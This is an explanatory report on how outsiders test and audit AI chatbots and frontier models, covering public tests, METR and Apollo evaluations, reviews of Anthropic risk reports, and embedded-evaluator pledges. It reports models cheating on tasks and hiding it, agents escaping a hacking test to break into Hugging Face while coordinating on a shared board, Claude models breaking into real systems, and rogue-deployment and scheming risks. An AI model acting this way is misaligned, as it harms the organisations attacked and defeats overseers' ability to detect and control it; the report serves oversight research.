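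Parents have more reason to worry about the alerts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alert arrived. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. That is plausible, but a waiting period for new accounts would produce the same results, and only OpenAI's records could show which explanation is right.

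OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story. This general objection doesn't explain why a parent who had linked the accounts heard nothing. The before-and-after comparison may reflect a new model as well as the new mode if the second round of testing ran into September, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The institute receives money from makers of some of the products it tests, though it says it alone controls its results.

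### What these tests can and cannot establish

A single documented answer, such as a chatbot giving a voter the wrong election date, can prove that a failure happens, whatever the company's intentions or the chatbot's average performance. A larger test can also support comparisons if the testers ask every chatbot the same questions at about the same time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue compared languages this way and found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

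Public tests can be very large. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days to study AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. But the number of queries doesn't make them representative of private conversations, which outsiders can sample only if a law opens the company's records, as EU rules do for some research on the largest services. And a test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on how common they can be, as the sampling calculation for auditors showed.

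Outsiders also struggle to find out why a chatbot fails. Gemini's poor sourcing in the news study could have come from the model, its search tool or Google's instructions to it, and each would need a different fix. Safeguards are hard to judge for the same reason. SecureBio could trace GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals to the filters only because it had access to variants without those filters.

Public tests can't answer every question. Customers can't test a model that a company uses only internally. They also can't find out whether OpenAI's staff knew before the launch that alerts might not reach parents, or who decided to go ahead. An auditor would need documents and interviews for that.

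### Account bans, legal threats and silent updates

Outsiders can ask a chatbot about polling places without breaking any rules, but much safety testing does break them. Testers who jailbreak a chatbot (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) behave like the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argued that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research on safety and trustworthiness, which exposed researchers to bans and legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. The Federation of American Scientists noted that AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but judged almost a year later that few had kept the promise. These complaints date from 2024, and companies may have changed their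 terms since.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest researchers from legal action by the company if they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from termination. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if they lose access halfway through a study. The technical safe harbour is probably harder to provide, because a company cannot identify a researcher from a jailbreak attempt alone, and an attacker could claim to be one. Advance registration would help, but it would also reveal who is testing and let the company treat those accounts differently.

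Neither commitment would prevent unannounced updates. Someone who tests the public website may not know which version of the model answered, and the company can change instructions or filters between two runs. An API usually lets testers choose a named version, but that version may lack the consumer product's safeguards. Testers can address this by recording the date and full text of every answer and repeating the test often, though repetition is expensive when people grade the answers.

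### How public tests measure up

Public tests come closer to meeting the coverage condition for standard practice than the other four conditions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting test included six chatbots, and no company could opt out by declining to cooperate. Testers also publish their results, often with enough detail for others to repeat the work.

These outside tests do much worse on regularity and shared criteria. The BBC tested news answers twice and the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after a launch, but each group decides whether to test again. The groups also define failure differently, so readers can compare chatbots within the EBU's study, but not the study's 45% with Forum AI's 90%.

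Most testers are independent of the companies, though broadcasters have a commercial interest and industry funds some child-safety work. But their access is too limited to meet the fourth condition. They can check claims about what ChatGPT tells a teenager, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it tested the chatbot.

Companies that do badly in these tests mostly face embarrassment. Google said that some of the answers in the propaganda test had already changed, which suggests that publicity may have some effect. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's rating was not binding, so it could only "call on" OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens.

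## Tests and reviews at the companies' invitation

Outsiders need permission from a chatbot's maker to test it before release, switch off its filters or read internal records. Several companies now invite assessors to do some of this. But the company decides whether an assessment happens and what the assessor sees, and it can usually keep non-public information out of the published account.

### A pre-release test from contract to publication

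Most invitations are to test a model shortly before release. A well-documented example is the June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own and what harm could follow. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it API access to the final model. OpenAI also provided a variant without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Evaluators may have very little time, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

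METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

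METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. The test ended much as an audit would, with a conclusion about a written criterion, but OpenAI, the company under examination, had supplied the benchmark scores.

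METR also found some reassurance in the model's bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably notice more serious misalignment too. This inference is reasonable but limited. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Test behaviour therefore cannot settle whether a model is seriously misaligned, and METR acknowledges that settling this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

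OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before METR could publish it. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR published its own summary, while Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra appeared in OpenAI's system card.

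In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, the METR test comes closest to AAL-1, because METR took the company's written answers largely on trust.

### Who does the testing

METR, then called ARC Evals, published results on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. By the end of 2024 it had also tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model tests. Every listed test since January 2025 that involved a developer was with OpenAI or Anthropic. The models in these tests include GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 3.7 and, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

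Other assessors focus on different dangers. Apollo looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reviewed the chemical and biological risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk of a catastrophe involving known types of weapon "very low but not negligible", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and reported security flaws to the company.

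These assessors mostly look for catastrophic risks, although far more users are likely to meet the kinds of harm that the public tests covered.

Giving outsiders access to a model can be dangerous, so companies have reasons besides secrecy to be careful about whom they invite. On 4 August the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its cyber safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive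 information.

Apollo's more basic objection to pre-release testing is that it may come too late. A model might begin to scheme partway through training, and the scheming could be hidden by the end. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and the developer's response to warning signs, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains. Apollo has already studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. A single scenario is weak evidence about the o3 that customers used, but it suggests a model's behaviour can change a lot during training. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

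### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reviewing such a report means checking the company's reasoning and evidence, which is closer to auditing than running new tests is. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developers. In March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak. METR said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

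METR was more critical in its May review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

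METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, too late to inform Anthropic's decision to release the model. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic then planned changes to the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended the first to readers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still criticised the survey and the failure to consider a partial speed-up. Neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model Anthropic had announced in April.

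Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, led to two more reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

The other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), returned in November to the subject of the May dispute. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time METR had seen extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most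 of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR first criticised Anthropic's evidence, then questioned whether the company's models had passed a warning line. The second kind of finding is more useful because it concerns a standard that Anthropic set for itself. But Anthropic was not obliged to commission either review or to adopt METR's view.

### The first Frontier Risk Report

METR carried out its broadest assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot published on 19 May, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

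METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

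METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use in the public report. They could redact or anonymise details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report as a whole. This arrangement was better than the one for the later GPT-5.6 Sol test.

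The pilot had a serious weakness as a source of public accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then left. METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and it openly acknowledges that this affected the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

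The pilot examined whole companies instead of single models, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. In separate three-week exercises that year, assessors found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

### A sealed test of Gemini

An evaluator that tests a model through the company's API has to send its questions to the company. The company could then train later models on them, which would make the test worthless. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies almost never hand over the weights. In August 2026 AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage founded, reported on a pilot with Google that tried to solve both problems.

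AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. They first approved the code that would run inside it. Google's model weights and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave encrypted, and the hardware produced evidence that the approved code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons.

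The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in a family that was by then more than a year old. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, as MINT Research notes. The pilot is good evidence that two parties can test a commercial model without exposing the test questions or the model's weights, but the public learned nothing from it about whether Gemini is safe. It was also much narrower than the audits AVERI campaigns for, since AVERI did not examine Google's records or safety practices.

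Even the sealed design relied on Google in places. AVERI could not inspect everything, because adapting the model to run entirely on open code was too much work. Google's services also signed and checked the evidence about which code was running. According to the technical report, the extra computing cost was below 5%, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Those costs could fall if companies reuse the same contracts and code. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret questions.

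AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### Investigations after AI agents hacked other organisations

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it after escaping from an internal hacking test. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results four weeks later in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

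They spent six days at OpenAI and investigated seven questions that they had agreed with the company:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

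OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its response was adequate.

The original plan allowed only two days. The researchers first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts, which covered the vast majority of the agents involved. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly, but they had no right to those visits or to the additional data.

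The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, though the agents were less reliable than people and hard to check. OpenAI gave them free use of its models for this, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, and raised their usage limit tenfold between the first and last visits. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers had no access to it either.

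OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from the investigation's general scope and terms. It allowed 30 of the private report's more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions about the text.

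The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Outsiders could have learned far less from public information, but the agreed scope left out much that was later reported. According to TechSpot, Reuters reported that investigators had found unauthorised communication between agents on more than 10 other websites.

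Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony. Their criticism is fair, though it is aimed more at the lack of such a body than at the researchers. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow for the breach to trigger mandatory reporting.

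Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. While gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic noticed transcripts that its first search had missed, and found a fourth case in them. An outside partner had built all the tests involved, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

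Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and that Claude Mythos 5 had been reckless. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

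METR's agreement to investigate these incidents is broader than the one for Hugging Face. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In early December 2026, METR's home page featured no report on the incidents, so it is too early to tell how much of what METR learns will become public.

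### Which chatbots have had an outside assessment

In 2025 and 2026, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all gave outside assessors some non-public access. Most of the assessors' work was on models or the companies' internal agents, and much less was on the finished chatbots.

METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement. Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models, so an assessor can study their internals without permission. But only the company can open its safety records or show how it runs its chatbot. xAI has given METR access and free usage, but METR lists no report on Grok. An assessment may have taken place even where the table is marked "Not confirmed", because evaluators and government institutes do not publish all their work.

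| Chatbot (company) | Assessment with non-public access, 2025–2026 | Assessors and subject |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models; Apollo on GPT-6 Astra; SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra; Frontier Risk Report |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | METR on Claude Opus 5.5 and the risk reports; UK AI Security Institute on Claude Mythos 5; Frontier Risk Report |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Frontier Risk Report; sealed tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI and Singapore's institute |
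| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | Frontier Risk Report, on internal models and agents |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Not confirmed for Copilot itself | Assessors have tested OpenAI models, which Copilot has relied on heavily |
| Grok (xAI) | Not confirmed | METR has received access but lists no report |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | Not confirmed | METR tested models without the company |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Not confirmed | METR tested models without the company |
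| Kimi (Moonshot) | Not confirmed | METR lists no report |

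## Evaluators inside the companies and what they may publish

Most of the invited assessments lasted days or weeks, and the company chose what the assessors saw. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with some of the access its employees have.

### The September pledges and the open letter

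Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first to pledge, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that evaluators would work inside his company with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On 12 September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Reuters reports that OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

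These phrases leave companies a lot of discretion. Amodei's covers key findings, so a company could keep the promise and still remove the evidence behind a finding. OpenAI's is vaguer and could mean that OpenAI won't rewrite an assessor's text, or that it won't hold anything back from publication.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published an open letter on what embedding would need in order to work. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories asked for:

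- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors have;
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish the results;
- protection from coercion and retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different perspectives and specialities.

Members of the coalition were likely to do this work themselves, so they were also publicly negotiating their own terms. Still, a financial auditor would find most of the conditions ordinary. Access to the board is probably the least obvious, and it matters because an evaluator may need to report to someone above the managers whose work they are criticising.

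### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). As described, this access comes close to meeting the first condition in the open letter.

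Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can require redactions, which could remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion itself. This is still better than METR's position in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

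A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject and terms.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for METR's November assessment, which began before the announcement | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
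| Systems open to them | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training checkpoints, data, monitoring records and documents, depending on the assessment |
| Choice of questions | METR's published reviews have mostly followed the topics of Anthropic's risk reports | A scope agreed with each assessor; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
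| Redaction rights | Anthropic may remove non-public information but may not veto conclusions | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Right to disclose redactions | METR may say that Anthropic redacted something and whether findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

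Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports.

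METR's first task at OpenAI is to search for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The search covers failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can choose its own searches and experiments within that run.

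Goodfire studies the internals of models and will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is certainly closer to consulting than to auditing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought, and review selected evaluations, safety documents and many old transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Disagreements can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI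 Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so inside access adds most where they can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. At least one of the models open to Transluce is internal-only. If Transluce finds something alarming in it, the board committee will learn of it, but Transluce can't tell the public.

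Another unusual restriction is that Apollo may not publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from records. This would apply if an engineer said that a manager had dismissed a warning from the monitoring system. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that most often reveals a gap between written policy and practice. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

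Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, which had already reviewed biological risks from Claude. Anthropic is also in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. The consulting firm Accenture has a broader role through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Faculty will test and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

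### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR published the first major result of its deeper access to Anthropic on 5 November. It had asked how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. The answer matters because each generation of models may help to build the next, which could leave less and less time to notice and fix problems.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Anthropic announced employee-like access only after nine of the eleven weeks had passed, so the assessment is a better test of the redaction terms than of that access. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

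The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from several stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

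The result depends quite heavily on method, and other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

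AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a broader claim than METR's. A model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, and more slowly on messier work.

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its published August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The internal version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more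 informative than "less than two".

A reader could easily have taken Anthropic's public sentence to mean 1.3, though the sentence wasn't false. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem from the public report. This finding is small compared with the headline estimate, but it is close to the kind of problem auditors are meant to find, and the redactions didn't remove it.

### What a reader can still rely on

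Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR used its right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

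The AECI analysis is the part outsiders can dispute, because METR shows how the estimate changes with the method. On its own, the analysis supports a weaker conclusion than the headline. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but one alternative estimate is 1.1, which would be barely noticeable.

The case for a doubling therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger argument than the one it was free to publish, which is plausible given what METR says about the unpublished evidence. But METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who can't see the evidence, might well interpret it differently.

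Readers have even less evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Because of that redaction, outsiders can also do little to test the view in METR's companion review that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

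Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Its agreement is some evidence for them, since Anthropic holds all the data and could have disputed them. But it isn't independent confirmation, and a company courting investors has little to lose if people think it is making rapid progress.

So readers mostly rely on METR's competence and honesty. There are decent grounds for trusting both. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, published alternative estimates that weaken its headline result, and disclosed the redactions prominently. Alphabet's shareholders also rely on an auditor's word, but a regulator inspects that auditor, while METR's reading of the redacted evidence has had no such check.

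### The trade-secret argument

The argument over publication began before any of these agreements became public. On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being at more than one company at a time.

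Both measures have drawbacks. Staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Few organisations can do this work, so METR is now at both companies, and such a rule would presumably require a separate METR team for each. OpenAI's published protocols address the same concern with less interference, through cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

The fear is reasonable. Someone who knows how Anthropic divides its computing power between stages of training, and what it gained from each, could save a competitor months of experiments. Publishing such details would also be counterproductive for safety if the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, because they would help others speed it up. Another person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. In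 METR's assessment the overlap was almost complete, because the speed of research was confidential and was also what METR was assessing.

These arguments against publication are much weaker, however, against letting a trusted body read the material in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

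Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic could object to sharing trade secrets with the committee, because every additional reader makes a leak more likely and a committee of politicians is not especially secure. Specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, might be able to check METR's reasoning on the committee's behalf. Byrne does not need to see the secrets if someone he trusts can tell him whether they support the conclusion. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

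### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

OpenAI has so far not given its assessors access comparable to an employee's. Transluce wrote before it started that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had also said that the terms of its pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He himself welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them and the assessors are credible, but argues that the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised on 12 September.

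OpenAI presented the pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. He is more troubled that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise, which he reads as a possible retreat. The pilots may also be an early step, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details. OpenAI also chose four assessors with different specialities, as the open letter had asked companies to do.

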